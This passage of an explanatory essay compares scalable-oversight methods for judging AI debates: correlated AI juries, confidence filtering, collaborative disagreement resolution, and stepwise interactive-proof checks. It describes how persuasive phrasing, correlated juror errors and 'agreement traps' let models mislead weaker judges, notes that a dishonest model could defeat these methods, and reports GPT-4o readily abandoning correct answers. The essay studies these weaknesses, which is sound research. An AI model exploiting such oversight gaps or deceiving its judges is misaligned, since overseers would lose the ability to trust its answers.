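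With the smaller effect, a jury is still slightly more accurate than one juror, but the phrase lowers its accuracy much more. Accuracy falls by 9 points for a single juror, about 16 for five jurors and 29 for 25. Adding jurors makes verdicts more accurate only while the typical juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and a shared taste for balanced sentences makes each juror less likely to be right.

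A jury helps protect against phrasing only if its members react to phrasing differently. People may vary enough for this to help. Two researchers who labelled annoying uses of "rather than" seldom picked the same ones. Copies of one AI model vary far less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate within AI juries on a test of judging ability, where 0 means that the jurors err independently and 1 means that they always err together. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models, and between 0.66 and 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either.

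*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how such correlation affects a vote. *K* jurors with an average correlation of *ρ* are worth about *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) independent jurors, so five jurors with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04. In the study's test, the best panel of three AI judges scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost.

Carro and colleagues studied several questions that the jury paper left open, but their debaters argued for assigned statements and had not learned to look for claims on which the jurors would be wrong together. They note that debaters who had learned to do this would be the worst case, which matters most for the jury proposal.

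Their data also support the simpler approach of keeping only the verdicts that judges feel sure of. Human judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. With a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, and only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. This filter may not help against phrasing, because a sentence that feels like a proof could make a judge both wrong and more confident. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the mystery-story debates.

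### Debaters who may change their minds

Another approach removes the models' reason to be persuasive. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask two AI models with different answers to find the truth together. In each turn, both models identify the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

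The library dispute would depend on whether the stone gives the opening date. A model that could change its position might concede that the stone doesn't. A line about ink wouldn't help that model, and its reader would be another capable model that had seen the same records.

The researchers used 620 difficult questions, mostly scientific and academic, on which one model was right and the other wrong. Average accuracy across the experiments was as follows:

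| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants, one for each answer | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The gain over debate is substantial, but little of it comes from the judge. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, and only 12 other cases reached it with a dispute still open. The method is supposed to narrow a disagreement to something a weak judge can check, but here the judge almost always approved an answer the models had already agreed on. Always trusting the stronger model of each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, though a real judge might not know which model was stronger.

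When both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge nearly always followed them. GPT-4o was particularly easy to sway, switching to its partner's answer in 86% of its turns and giving up a right answer for a wrong one in 36%. If phrasing contributed to any of those switches, disagreement resolution moved the problem from the judge to the debaters, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether it did. They also assumed that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they expect a dishonest model to defeat their method as easily as it defeats debate. With a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

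### Checking one step at a time

Under a stricter rule, a well-phrased sentence would not count as evidence. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who reviews a single claim from an AI model through a series of small checks. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim. The person may also ask for explanations, but these only guide later checks and don't count as evidence.

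One example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no clashes. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a clash fails with a probability of at least 1/*J*, regardless of what the model says in its defence or how eloquently it says it.

More checks catch more false claims, but they also give true claims more chances to fail by mistake. Suppose a false claim would fail a random check a quarter of the time, the checks are independent, and the reviewer gets 3% of them wrong. After 11 checks, a false claim has less than a 5% chance of surviving even if every mistake favours it, but a true claim has only about a 72% chance if every mistake counts against it. Smaller checks help when the reviewer is less likely to get each one wrong. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which a series of easy checks provides a guarantee that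 one hard check requiring the same effort cannot.

These guarantees depend on knowing the error rates beforehand, and the study's simulations used AI models in place of people. The answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate for only some pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues also describe 2020 experiments in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

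A judge could check parts of the library dispute in this way, by looking for the date 1898 on the stone and for any mention of readers in the minutes. Both debaters would pass these checks. The judge would then have to decide how much a date on a building reveals about its opening. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that breaking up a hard research question often leaves pieces like this, on which even experts disagree. Phrasing could still influence the judge there, but the opponent would know which step to attack.
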